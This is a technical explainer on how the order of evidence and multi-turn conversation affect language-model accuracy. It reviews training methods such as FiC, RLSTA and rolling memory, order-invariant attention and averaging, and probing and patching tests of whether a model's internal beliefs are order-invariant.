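These results are from 2025, and newer models may lose less. The sharded version had a scoring advantage because the model could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

Laban and colleagues used shuffled concatenation only to select tasks. They kept a task if its concatenated and shuffled versions both scored at least 80% as high as the full version, which removed tasks where the order made a large difference. The 95.1% figure therefore doesn't show that order was harmless. The comparison between the concatenated and sharded versions is more reliable because both use the same shards.

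### How much damage do the model's own replies do?

The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, chose and reworded each shard to fit the conversation, so the sharded and concatenated versions differ in more than the replies. Another experiment better isolates the effect of the replies. Laban and colleagues ended each sharded conversation with a message restating everything the user had said, then let the model answer again. They also tried restating all earlier information at every turn. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks.

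| Model | Concatenated | Sharded | Restated at the end | Restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final message contains all the information in the concatenated prompt, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when the conversation came before it. Spreading the information over several turns can't explain that gap, so the models' earlier replies are the likely cause. Restating the facts recovered 16 to 18 points, although some of that gain may come from the extra attempt.

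A model's replies seem to do harm mainly when later information makes them wrong. Laban and colleagues also had the models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence hardly affects the translation of earlier ones, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse than when it received the whole document at once. On maths and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models that answer early have to guess the missing facts, and they often keep those guesses after the user supplies the correct information.

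The summary task in Laban and colleagues' study does show order bias across turns. The simulated user supplied two documents per turn, and the documents were randomly assigned to turns. After eight turns, documents from the latest turn received 20% of the citations, while those from the second and third turns received 8% each, compared with 12.5% per turn under an even split. Stronger models generally had a smaller imbalance.

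Repeated runs of the same conversation also varied widely. With both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, the gap between GPT-4o's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on a task averaged 29.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the full version. Different shard orders may explain some of this variation, but small differences in an early reply can also grow over the conversation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

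### Found in Conversation

A model that solves a problem in one prompt but fails in a conversation can serve as its own teacher. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, use this idea in a method called FiC. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits school maths problems into three to eight shards each.
2. The model trains on conversations built from these shards. While facts are missing, the target reply says so or asks for one of them. The target for the last turn is usually a correct answer that the same model gave to the concatenated version.
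3. A copy of the model, the student, goes through a sharded conversation and writes its own replies. The original model, the teacher, reads all the shards in one prompt and writes an answer.
4. Both models process the teacher's answer token by token. Training changes the student's LoRA matrices so that its probabilities for each next token move closer to the teacher's.

If $p_t^T$ and $p_t^S$ are the teacher's and student's probability distributions at token $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens, the loss in the last step is

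$$\ell=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\tfrac12D(p_t^T\,\|\,m_t)+\tfrac12D(p_t^S\,\|\,m_t)\right],\qquad m_t=\tfrac12(p_t^T+p_t^S).$$

The expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The student's earlier replies affect its distribution, but the loss doesn't score them.

The table shows accuracy on 103 maths problems, with ten conversations per problem. The gap is the difference between the original model's concatenated and sharded scores.

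| Model | Concatenated, before | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Gap closed | Concatenated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% | 88.0 |

FiC closed 75% to 100% of the gap, but it also lowered the smallest model's score on the concatenated version by 7.6 points. The other models' scores changed much less.

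The student improved more when it practiced with its own replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of training raised sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the teacher raised it to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection and to 71.7% when the student wrote them. The share of conversations in which the model gave no answer even after receiving all the facts also fell, from 22.2% before training to 3.3% afterwards. If the model answered those extra conversations correctly at its usual rate of about 72%, this change would explain about half of its 27-point gain.

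Chen and colleagues then adapted the trained models to database queries and software tools, using 45 to 201 examples per task. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on sharded database queries, close to its concatenated score of 65.4%.

FiC's training data included conversations with the same shards in different orders, a form of shuffle augmentation. Chen and colleagues also used a shuffled version to check that each split preserved the problem. In testing, the simulated user chose the order as the conversation went on. Chen and colleagues report average accuracy over these conversations, but not how often a model gives the same answer to the same shards in different orders.

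Closing the gap in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is order-invariant. If Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.7% in each of two fixed orders, its flip rate could be anywhere from zero, if it made the same errors in both, to 56.6%, if it missed entirely different problems.

Minimizing the loss doesn't necessarily push the flip rate towards zero. Chen and colleagues define the teacher's prompt as the shards of the conversation joined in sequence. If the teacher's shards are reordered whenever the conversation is, the student can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's order bias. Giving the teacher the shards in one fixed order would train the student towards the same answer for every order of the conversation.

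### Reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the model's tendency to repeat its earlier reasoning. In one example, a user asks what John's physical therapy cost, then reveals the number of sessions, their length and the hourly price one at a time. Before learning the price, the model invented an insurance policy that covered 80% of the cost. It still applied that discount once it had the price, and answered $600 instead of the correct $3,000.

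GPT-4o attributed more than 70% of the examined failures to earlier replies. The problems were selected because the model usually solved them in one prompt, which makes independent mistakes in the last turn less likely. The share could therefore be lower on harder problems.

Their method, RLSTA, trains only the final reply:

1. Collect conversations in which the facts arrive one by one, or in which the user first gives wrong facts and then corrects them.
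2. Keep those where the model is more accurate with all the correct facts in one prompt than at the end of the conversation.
3. Sample eight final replies to each conversation.
4. Reward correct replies, with a bonus for replies that the original model would find likely if it had read all the facts in one prompt.
5. Use GRPO to reinforce the replies that score above the group's average.

The reward for a reply $y$ with $n$ tokens is

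$$R(y)=V(y)+\frac18\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)^{1/n},$$

where $V(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $x$ is the prompt with all the facts, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The second term is the single-turn anchor. It is never more than 1/8, so a correct reply can't score below the group's average if at least one of the eight is wrong. If all eight are correct, the anchor alone decides which ones training reinforces.

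The training set had only 500 conversations for the Qwen models and 600 for Llama, all on school maths. The table shows accuracy when facts arrive one by one.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, GRPO alone | Maths, RLSTA | Code, before | Code, RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 22.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 37.0 | 55.2 |
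| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 14.0 | 20.5 |

In all four models, ordinary GRPO produced more than half of the improvement in maths. The anchor added 4 to 8 points. It may be most useful where no program can check the answer, since training with the anchor alone did about as well in one comparison. Recovery was less complete outside maths. After RLSTA, Qwen2.5-7B did as well in conversations as in single prompts on maths, but its conversation score was only 69% of its single-prompt score on database queries and 60% on code.

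The main tests presented the facts in a fixed sequence. In one other test, a simulated user chose which fact to give next. There, RLSTA raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths accuracy from 44.3% to 65.4%, still below the model's 75.4% with everything in one prompt. None of these tests compared different orders of the same facts.

One experiment comes close to doing so. Chen and colleagues gave the models wrong facts and their corrections, either in two blocks (all the wrong facts, then all the corrections) or alternating (each wrong fact followed immediately by its correction). The right answer is the same in both arrangements because each correction comes after the error it corrects.

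| Model | Blocks, before | Alternating, before | Blocks, RLSTA | Alternating, RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.6 | 47.1 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | 54.2 | 79.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 61.5 | 85.8 | 86.3 |

RLSTA improved accuracy in both arrangements for all three models, but it made two of them more sensitive to the arrangement. The accuracy gap between arrangements grew from 0.5 to 9.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B and from 2.6 to 19.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, while it shrank from 4.1 to 0.5 for Qwen3-4B. The block arrangement may have benefited more in the Qwen2.5 models because it ends with a run of correct facts, as the training conversations do.

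### A rolling memory

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, remove the growing conversation from the model's input. After each shard, the model writes a note of at most 256 tokens, and it sees only this note, the question and the next shard at the following turn. If $q$ is the question, $m_t$ the note and $s_t$ the new shard, the model samples

$$m_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q,m_t,s_t).$$

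After the last shard, the model answers using only the question and the final note. For each problem, training runs this process four times and scores each final answer as right or wrong. A run's advantage is its score minus the four runs' average score. Every note in the run gets the same advantage as the answer, so the model gets no direct signal about what a good note contains.

Training on sharded school maths raised accuracy with the rolling memory from 19.9% to 79.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model and from 37.0% to 87.7% for Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, a harder set of problems absent from training, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 55.0% for the Qwen2.5 model and from 26.0% to 63.8% for Qwen3-4B. The starting scores are low partly because the models had never used such a memory before training. Qwen3-4B also needed space to reason, and its trained MATH500 score fell to 51.6% when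 the limit per response was 512 tokens instead of 1,024.

A fairer baseline is a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same shards with access to the whole conversation. The memory-trained models beat it by 15.2 to 35.6 points, even when they could also read the whole conversation at test time. Luo and colleagues suggest that compressing information teaches a model to combine facts more reliably. Both models are from the Qwen family, so the result needs replication in others.

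The set-up also avoids much of the problem that Laban and colleagues found. The model has the question at every turn and writes notes instead of replies to a user, so nothing prompts it to answer before it has all the facts. A chatbot would still have to reply to the user after each message.

In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues don't permute the shards of a problem in training or testing. One training variant puts the full question at a random position among irrelevant passages. This teaches the model to find relevant text wherever it appears, but not to ignore the order of evidence, because there is only one relevant piece.

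### When does a memory forget the order?

A rolling memory can be invariant to order. Let $u(m,e)$ be the memory after a model with memory $m$ reads evidence $e$. The final memory is the same for every order if

$$u(u(m,a),b)=u(u(m,b),a)$$

for every memory $m$ and every pair of pieces $a$ and $b$, because swapping neighbours repeatedly can turn any order into any other. A running total of decibans satisfies this condition. In the well example, it reaches 7.8 in all six orders.

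A limit on the memory can break the condition by making the final total depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the total can't go above 5 decibans. With the samples in the order 6.0, −3.0, 4.8, the memory holds 5.0, then 2.0, then 5.0. In the order 4.8, 6.0, −3.0, it holds 4.8, then 5.0, then 2.0. A 256-token note has a similar weakness, since the model has to drop information before it reads the later evidence. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't directly correct this, because a note can depend on the order and still lead to the right answer in the orders used for training.

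A May 2026 study of sequential belief updating found that the same observations led to different final states when revealed in different orders. The three training methods above don't test for this order dependence. They also don't train the model to hold the right belief after each piece of evidence, whereas Bayesian fine-tuning does so over five rounds.

A system can avoid the effect of earlier replies without training. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said when a conversation goes wrong, then take the result to a new conversation. A program could do the same by collecting the user's messages into one list and discarding the replies. This is the concatenated version, whose score Chen, Wu and Leskovec treat as the ceiling for FiC, although none of the four training-free methods they compared with FiC starts afresh in this way. The model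 may still be sensitive to the order of the list, but the program could then average over orders or use position-invariant attention. The program would need to detect when the user has finished, and it could shuffle the messages safely only if none of them corrects an earlier one.

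## When would removing order sensitivity remove information?

Every remedy needs someone to specify which items are exchangeable, and the model doesn't check that choice. With PINE, a user marks the documents. With averaging, a program selects which items to shuffle. With shuffle augmentation, whoever builds the training data decides which reordered copies keep their target answer.

Suppose a user receives the message "the meeting is at 3", followed by "the meeting is now at 4". The later message gives the current time, so the meeting is at 4. If the messages arrived in the opposite order, the meeting would be at 3. The messages are not exchangeable, because the first order is much more probable than the second if the meeting is at 4.

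Suppose one message gives a time of 3, a later message changes it to 4, and someone treats the two messages as exchangeable. If an ordinary model gives the right time a probability of 0.95 in either order, averaging over both orders gives 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, even though each order alone shows which time is right. PINE and Set-LLM give the same time in both orders, so they must be wrong in one. Shuffle augmentation adds a training copy in which the message about 3 comes last but the target is still 4, which teaches the model to ignore the latest update. A consistency loss penalises the model for answering differently in the two orders.

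When averaging fails in this way, the disagreement between orders at least gives a warning, and the rule for declining to answer in *Predictable Compression Failures* would apply. If 4 is certainly right and the target reliability is 95%, the rule requires 2.65 nats of information. The two orders supply 1.52 on average, so the system declines. Invariant attention gives no such warning. A model could rely on the word "now" and answer 4 in both orders, which would look consistent and correct, but 4 would be wrong if the messages arrived in the opposite order.

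### Why an order-free predictor cannot be right on both orders

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DPPM*, give a short proof that this failure is unavoidable. Their system compresses a user's past conversations into a memory. It splits the history into segments, represents each segment as a vector $q_t$, and pools the vectors into a weighted sum,

$$\bar e=\sum_t w_t\odot q_t,$$

where the weights $w_t$ depend only on the segments' contents and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The proof has three steps:

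1. Reordering the segments moves each vector together with its weights. The sum has the same terms, so it doesn't change.
2. A predictor that receives only the question and this sum therefore has the same input in both orders.
3. A deterministic predictor gives the same answer to the same input. If the two orders require different answers, it is wrong on at least one.

The last two steps require only that the sum is invariant, so the argument also covers PINE, Set-LLM and averaging over all orders. A predictor that answers at random also has an expected accuracy of at most 50% over the two orders, because if it gives 4 a probability of $p$, it can give 3 at most $1-p$.

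For this reason, DPPM has a second path that reads the segments in chronological order and updates its state after each one. The table compares the two paths on questions about users' preferences. Each cell gives accuracy on two benchmarks, first PersonaMem-v2 and then PrefEval.

| Model | Pooled path only | Ordered path only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.2 / 79.8 | 37.7 / 79.4 | 40.3 / 79.2 |
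| Qwen3-4B | 48.1 / 84.6 | 49.8 / 86.0 | 54.2 / 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 / 82.7 | 40.0 / 84.5 | 45.2 / 84.8 |

The pooled path beat the ordered one in three of the six comparisons, so losing segment order does limited damage on these benchmarks. One reason may be that each segment is a continuous stretch of conversation, so pooling preserves a correction made in the same segment as the original statement. Using both paths scored 2.1 to 4.5 points higher on PersonaMem-v2 than using the better single path. Some of that gain could come from having two different summaries of the same history. Shuffling the segments in the ordered path would show how much of the gain depends on order.

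The proof assumes that the items don't record their order. If each message includes the time it was sent, a reader can identify the latest one whatever order the messages appear in, so the messages become exchangeable. Another solution is to put both meeting messages into one item, because PINE and Set-LLM preserve word order within items.

### A task where the first example matters

In a control for their experiment on token positions, Chlon and colleagues tested what happens when demonstrations are wrongly treated as exchangeable. The first demonstration in the prompt had a special meaning, so the model needed to know which one came first. Restarting the positions within each demonstration raised Qwen2.5-7B's log loss from 0.12 to 0.66, equivalent to a fall from 0.88 to 0.52 in the geometric mean of the probability given to the right answer. On exchangeable data, the same change raised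 log loss by only 0.02.

Restarting the positions didn't make the model more stable on this task either; the variance across orders rose from 0.0022 to 0.0105. Giving each demonstration a random offset was less harmful, with a log loss of 0.38. So the position encoding that causes order bias on exchangeable data carries information the model needs here.

The order-averaging gain is never negative, so it can't reveal a mistake like this. A more useful check compares the original order with random orders, scoring both against the original answer. If the items are exchangeable, the original order should have no systematic advantage unless the model's order bias favors it.

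On MMLU, the worked examples pass this check. Chlon and colleagues found a log loss of 0.7243 in the original order and an average of 0.7235 in random orders. The answer options fail it, since Yoon and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.3% with the options in their original order and 65.5% on average after reordering. Some questions have options such as "None of the above", whose meaning depends on their place in the list. But the model may also have been trained on some of these questions in their original order, so failing the check doesn't prove that order carries information.

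### Routing between two models

Yoon and colleagues propose selective routing for datasets where the order of items matters in some inputs but not in others. It runs every question through both the unmodified model and RoToR, which sorts the items by a fixed rule. Each model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any answer letter. Selective routing adds 0.2 to the unmodified model's confidence, then takes the answer of whichever model has the higher score. Yoon and colleagues chose 0.2 using 1,531 validation questions.

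The table shows accuracy on MMLU in the original order, then the average accuracy over reorderings. The last column counts a question as correct if either model answers it correctly, which gives the highest accuracy any routing rule could achieve.

| Model | Unmodified | RoToR | Selective routing | Either model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 62.8 | 68.5 / 65.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
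| Qwen1.5-4B | 53.6 / 52.6 | 49.6 / 48.3 | 53.7 / 52.6 | 61.8 / 61.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 60.1 / 58.6 | 56.5 / 56.2 | 60.1 / 58.8 | 68.1 / 67.2 |

Routing recovers the accuracy that RoToR loses, but it barely improves on the unmodified model. In the original order, exactly one of the two Llama models (unmodified and RoToR) is correct on 18.5% of the questions. Always choosing the unmodified model gets 11.8 of those 18.5 percentage points, and routing gets 12.0.

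Routing also brings back the order sensitivity. With routing, Llama's accuracy falls by 2.8 points when the inputs are reordered, the same drop as without RoToR. Yoon and colleagues conclude that their method is robust because its accuracy drop over nine comparisons is not statistically significant, but six of those comparisons use RoToR without routing on another task. The average drop is 0.66 points, compared with 0.94 for the unmodified models, and the test statistic of 2.23 is just below the significance threshold of 2.31.

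The routing rule compares confidence without testing whether the items are exchangeable. An order-free model could be very confident that the meeting is at 4 when the latest message gives the time as 3. Many of the errors that routing corrects on MMLU probably don't come from lost order information, because alphabetical sorting mostly leaves lettered options in place and "None of the above" usually stays last. The mismatch with the model's training is a more likely cause. Yoon and colleagues recommend the unmodified model for chronological conversation histories.

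### Can order bias be useful?

Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks* that order bias is not always harmful, because some orders help a model find the right answer. When they reordered the answer options in MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 22.1 points lower than in the original order if it had to be right in every order, and 8.1 points higher if it had to be right in at least one. These figures are approximate, since another table in the paper implies that the first gap is 24.4 points.

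The comparison shows that order determines whether the model is right on about 30% of the questions. Even choosing the best order for each question would raise the model's score only from about 33%, in the original order, to about 41%.

Comparing a model's score when one correct order is enough with its score when every order must be correct can't show that order bias is useful. A model that always picks the second option is right in six of the 24 orders of any four-option question, so it would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, whatever the questions were. Random guessing in each order would score 99.9% and almost zero. A program can benefit from a favourable order only if it can find that order without access to the answer.

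Jiao and colleagues try to do this with EMBER, a network of about 2.4 million parameters trained on questions with known answers. It reads the question and options, scores every possible order, and gives the language model the options in the highest-scoring one. This raised MMLU accuracy by 2.6 to 8.5 points across six models. EMBER chooses the same order however the options are listed, so it also removes nearly all order bias. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 39.5%, and 39.4% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right for every listing of the options.

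Some of the gain may come from EMBER learning to answer the questions itself and moving likely answers to positions the language model favours. Jiao and colleagues found that EMBER moved correct answers towards such positions, but only by a few percentage points. Training a network of the same size to answer the questions directly would show how much this matters. EMBER's success doesn't mean that the original order carried information, since the right option is the same in all 24 orders. The network has to score every order, so the method would be impractical for ten documents.

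### Partly ordered evidence

In some inputs, the order of only some items matters. Suppose one more message says "the room is 12" and another says "bring the budget". These two can go anywhere, but the update to the meeting time must stay after the original time. Of the 24 possible orders of the four messages, 12 keep the update after the original. An order is admissible if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, as these 12 do.

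Chlon and colleagues' decomposition holds for averages over any set of admissible orders, with any weights. A program could therefore average over these 12 orders without losing the update. If the two meeting messages arrived in the opposite order, the other 12 orders would be admissible, and the averaged answer could correctly change to 3. For retrieved passages, they used 12 or 16 orders per question, based on splitting the search results into six consecutive bands. Twelve passages in bands of two have 64 possible orders if passages can move only within their band, compared with about 479 million if they can move anywhere.

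Search rankings are harder to classify than the meeting messages. Reordering the passages doesn't change the correct answer, but a good ranking indicates which passages are likely to be relevant. In *CORD*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model to ignore this information. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on MS MARCO, where a large search system ranks the passages, and on a multi-needle dataset where the ranking carries no useful information. They measured overlap with the reference answer on MS MARCO and sentence-level F1 on the other dataset.

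| Training | MS MARCO | Multi-needle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 56.5 |
| Original order only | 41.8 | – |
| Original order and reordered copies | 44.5 | 56.3 |
| Consistency loss with random orders | 36.9 | 57.9 |
| CORD | 44.7 | 58.7 |

The consistency loss lowered the score by 4.5 points where the ranking was informative and raised it by 1.4 where it was not. A model can reduce this loss by making its answer for the good ranking more like its worse answer for a random order. Training on reordered copies did not cause this drop on MS MARCO, perhaps because the model also trained on the original order and each copy kept the correct answer as its target.

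CORD keeps the consistency loss but limits the shuffling. For each question, it makes one version with the whole list shuffled and another with only the lower-ranked half shuffled. It then applies the loss between the original order and the shuffled version for which the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. On MS MARCO, CORD scored only 0.2 points higher than training on reordered copies, and the two methods tied when GPT-4 graded the answers. Its advantage was larger on the multi-needle data and on two other question-answering datasets, where it gained 2.5 to 4.9 points. Lee and colleagues tested only one model.

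Lee and colleagues also tried using the search system's relevance scores to decide where to start shuffling. The program finds the largest gap between neighbouring scores, keeps the passages above it in order, and shuffles the rest. With scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.55, it would keep the first two passages in place and shuffle the other three, leaving six possible orders instead of 120. The method raised the multi-needle score from 58.7 to 59.2. They report this test only for multi-needle data, where the ranking matters least, so it is unclear whether score gaps would identify the right cut-off for search results whose order is informative.

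## After training, are a model's internal beliefs order-invariant, or only its answers?

Shuffle augmentation, consistency losses and agreement rewards all score a model's answers, not its hidden states. A model could satisfy them by forming the same belief for every input order, or by forming different hidden states that lead to the same answer. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that invariance in a network's early layers is enough to make its answer invariant, but isn't necessary.

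The attention rules in PINE and Set-LLM guarantee that a model's internal beliefs are order-invariant, as well as its answers. Averaging over orders leaves the hidden states of each run unchanged, so they can still depend on order. For a model trained on permuted evidence, the hidden states have to be checked directly. The difference matters because a model that consistently answers "contaminated" might still give order-dependent advice on whether to take more samples.

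### Three tests

Suppose a researcher runs a model on the same evidence in two orders and saves the hidden states from both runs. The simplest test measures the distance between them. The final token's states are directly comparable, but each piece of evidence first needs matching with its counterpart in the other order. With more than two orders, one can use a measure that Kvinge and colleagues developed for rotated images:

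$$E=\frac1M\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_g\,\lVert h_g(x)-\bar h(x)\rVert.$$

Here $h_g(x)$ is the hidden state for evidence $x$ in order $g$, $\bar h(x)$ is its mean over orders, and $M$ is the average distance between the states for different inputs. Dividing by $M$ is necessary because hidden states have no natural scale. The test covers the whole hidden state, but it doesn't distinguish harmless differences, such as a record of which sample came first, from changes in belief.

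The second test trains a probe on hidden states from one order and applies it to hidden states from another. If the probe gives the same reading for the same evidence, the belief it measures hasn't changed. If the readings differ, either the belief has changed or the model encodes the same belief differently. Training a second probe on the other order helps distinguish the two.

The third test is activation patching between orders. The researcher copies hidden states from the first run into the second and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. This shows whether the difference between the states affects the answer. Copying the final token's whole state after the last layer always transfers the answer, because that state alone determines it. The test is therefore informative only when the researcher copies states from earlier layers or copies part of a state.

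The faulty updater from the well example shows why a good probe isn't enough. It adds half of the first sample's value, in decibans, to the total. A model could do this using a hidden state with two entries, the correct total and the first sample's value.

| Sample read first | Entry 1: correct total | Entry 2: first sample | Output in decibans | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 4 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 0.923 |
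| Ratio 0.5 | 7.8 | −3.0 | 6.3 | 0.809 |
| Ratio 3 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 0.912 |

A probe trained to predict the correct total would read the first entry and be right in every order. The model also uses this entry, since replacing it with the total from a different well would change the output by the full difference. But the answer depends on order because the output also uses the second entry. The distance test would detect the second entry, and patching would show that it affects the output, since copying it from the first row into the second would raise the output from 6.3 to 10.8 decibans. If the output didn't depend on the second entry, the states would be just as far apart, but the answer would be correct in every order.

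Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode some information from a model's hidden states, that changing those states changes the output, and that the model used the information to decide. They claim to show only the first two. In their main test, 50 open models judged which of two responses was better, on a benchmark where the better-looking response is the worse one. The models' verdicts, averaged over both orders, agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the same models' hidden states reached 84.6%.

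Part of that gap comes from length, since always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Averaging over orders lowered agreement slightly from 48.3%, because order bias had partly masked a bias towards longer responses. An order-averaged answer can therefore be invariant and still leave out useful information that each run contains.

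### Learned invariance in image models

Researchers first asked this question about images. An image classifier should usually give a rotated picture the same label as the original. Developers can train the classifier on rotated copies, which corresponds to shuffle augmentation, or build it from rotation-equivariant layers, which corresponds to position-invariant attention. Kvinge and colleagues compared the two approaches using rotations in steps of 45 degrees. They measured equivariance in the layers, and invariance in the features passed to the classifier and in the final probabilities.

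They conclude that training on rotated copies tends not to produce equivariant layers, and that the network becomes invariant by some other mechanism. By analogy, training on shuffled evidence could make a model's answers more consistent without making the hidden states of the evidence equivariant. In any case, a causal mask largely rules out equivariant hidden states.

Kvinge and colleagues also found problems with the distance test. Networks with random weights could be more invariant than trained ones, so a small distance may only mean that the network responds weakly to its input. The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity determined whether pretrained networks counted as more invariant. Invariance learned from rotated copies carried over slightly to corrupted images. The networks also appeared invariant on images from a very different domain, but Kvinge and colleagues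 suspect that the networks were just insensitive to those images.

### A count that the model uses

The two-entry updater is hypothetical, but Chlon and colleagues found something similar in language models. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 0s and 1s from a source with an unknown rate of 1s. A Bayesian predicting the next symbol needs only the number of 1s and the length of the sequence, neither of which depends on order.

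Linear probes recovered these two numbers almost perfectly from both models, explaining 99.98% of the variance at the best layer. Some of that is easy, because the count grows with sequence length. For a fair coin and prefixes of 1 to 100 tosses, length alone would explain about 94% of the variance in the count. The probes explained less of the variance in the proportion of 1s, 90.4% for Qwen and 77.9% for Llama. A linear probe can't divide one decoded number by another, so these lower scores don't mean the models lacked information about the proportion.

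Chlon and colleagues then tested whether Qwen uses the count. They took pairs of prompts with different counts, identified a small set of directions in the hidden state that carried the difference, and copied only the components along those directions from one run into the other. A score of 0 means the copying had no effect, and 1 means the output moved all the way to the other prompt's output.

| What they copied | Layer 24 | Layer 26 |
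|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Learned directions | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Random directions of equal size | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Almost all of the effect therefore passed through a few directions. Yet in the earlier test, the same model's predictions varied with the order of exchangeable demonstrations. The two experiments used different prompts, but together they suggest that a model can represent a count almost perfectly, use it, and still give answers that depend on order.

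This could happen in at least two ways. The output might also use other information that depends on order, as in the two-entry updater, or the count might contain small errors that vary with order. The patching experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its pairs had different counts. Copying the count directions between two orders of the same sequence would distinguish them. If copying didn't change the answer, the order dependence would have to come from another part of the state.

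### Bayesian fine-tuning on flight choices

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined models trained to infer a user's preferences over several rounds. The simulated user has fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each preference $\theta_k$ takes one of five values from −1 to 1. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user always prefers the flight with the highest utility,

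$$U(o,\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^4 o_k\,\theta_k,$$

where $o_k$ is the value of feature $k$ for flight $o$. Someone who picks a cheap flight of 18 hours over an expensive one of 8 hours, for example, probably cares more about price than about duration.

A program called the Bayesian assistant solves the task by Bayes' rule. After each round, it multiplies its belief in every combination of preferences by the probability of the user's choice under that combination. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. The user's preferences never change, so the rounds are exchangeable, and the assistant's belief after four rounds doesn't depend on their order.

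Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B from earlier work. The first had no training on the task. The oracle model learned to recommend the flight the user preferred. The Bayesian model learned to copy the assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. Even in the last round, the assistant's recommendation matches the user's choice only 81.1% of the time, because four choices aren't always enough to determine what the user wants.

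The table shows results from the fifth round. The belief error is the divergence between the belief that a linear probe decodes and the assistant's belief after four rounds, averaged over the four features. A uniform guess would have an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

| Measure | Untrained | Oracle model | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation agrees with the assistant | About 33% | 69% | 84% |
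| Belief error at the best layer | Near uniform guess | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Choice decoded by a probe agrees with the assistant | 37% | 71% | 87% |
| Score after patching a new belief | – | 0.52 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian model's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle model. The Bayesian model's uncertainty also followed the assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle model.

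In both trained models, the belief became decodable between layers 15 and 25 of 42. To test whether the models use it, Tsvilodub and colleagues took each strong preference, such as a strong liking for long flights, and averaged the hidden states of the 500 training conversations where the assistant held the most extreme belief about that preference. They mixed this average in equal parts with the hidden states of new conversations, at 33 tokens and eight layers.

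By the assistant's calculation, the new belief should change the recommendation in 31% to 38% of the conversations. The patching score averages the model's accuracy on conversations where the recommendation should change and its accuracy on those where it should stay the same, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. The Bayesian model scored 0.77, while the oracle model scored barely above 0.5. The belief seems to be spread widely, since patching only four tokens changed few recommendations. Probes could still decode the belief in the upper layers, but patching those layers had no effect, so the belief there no longer affected the answer.

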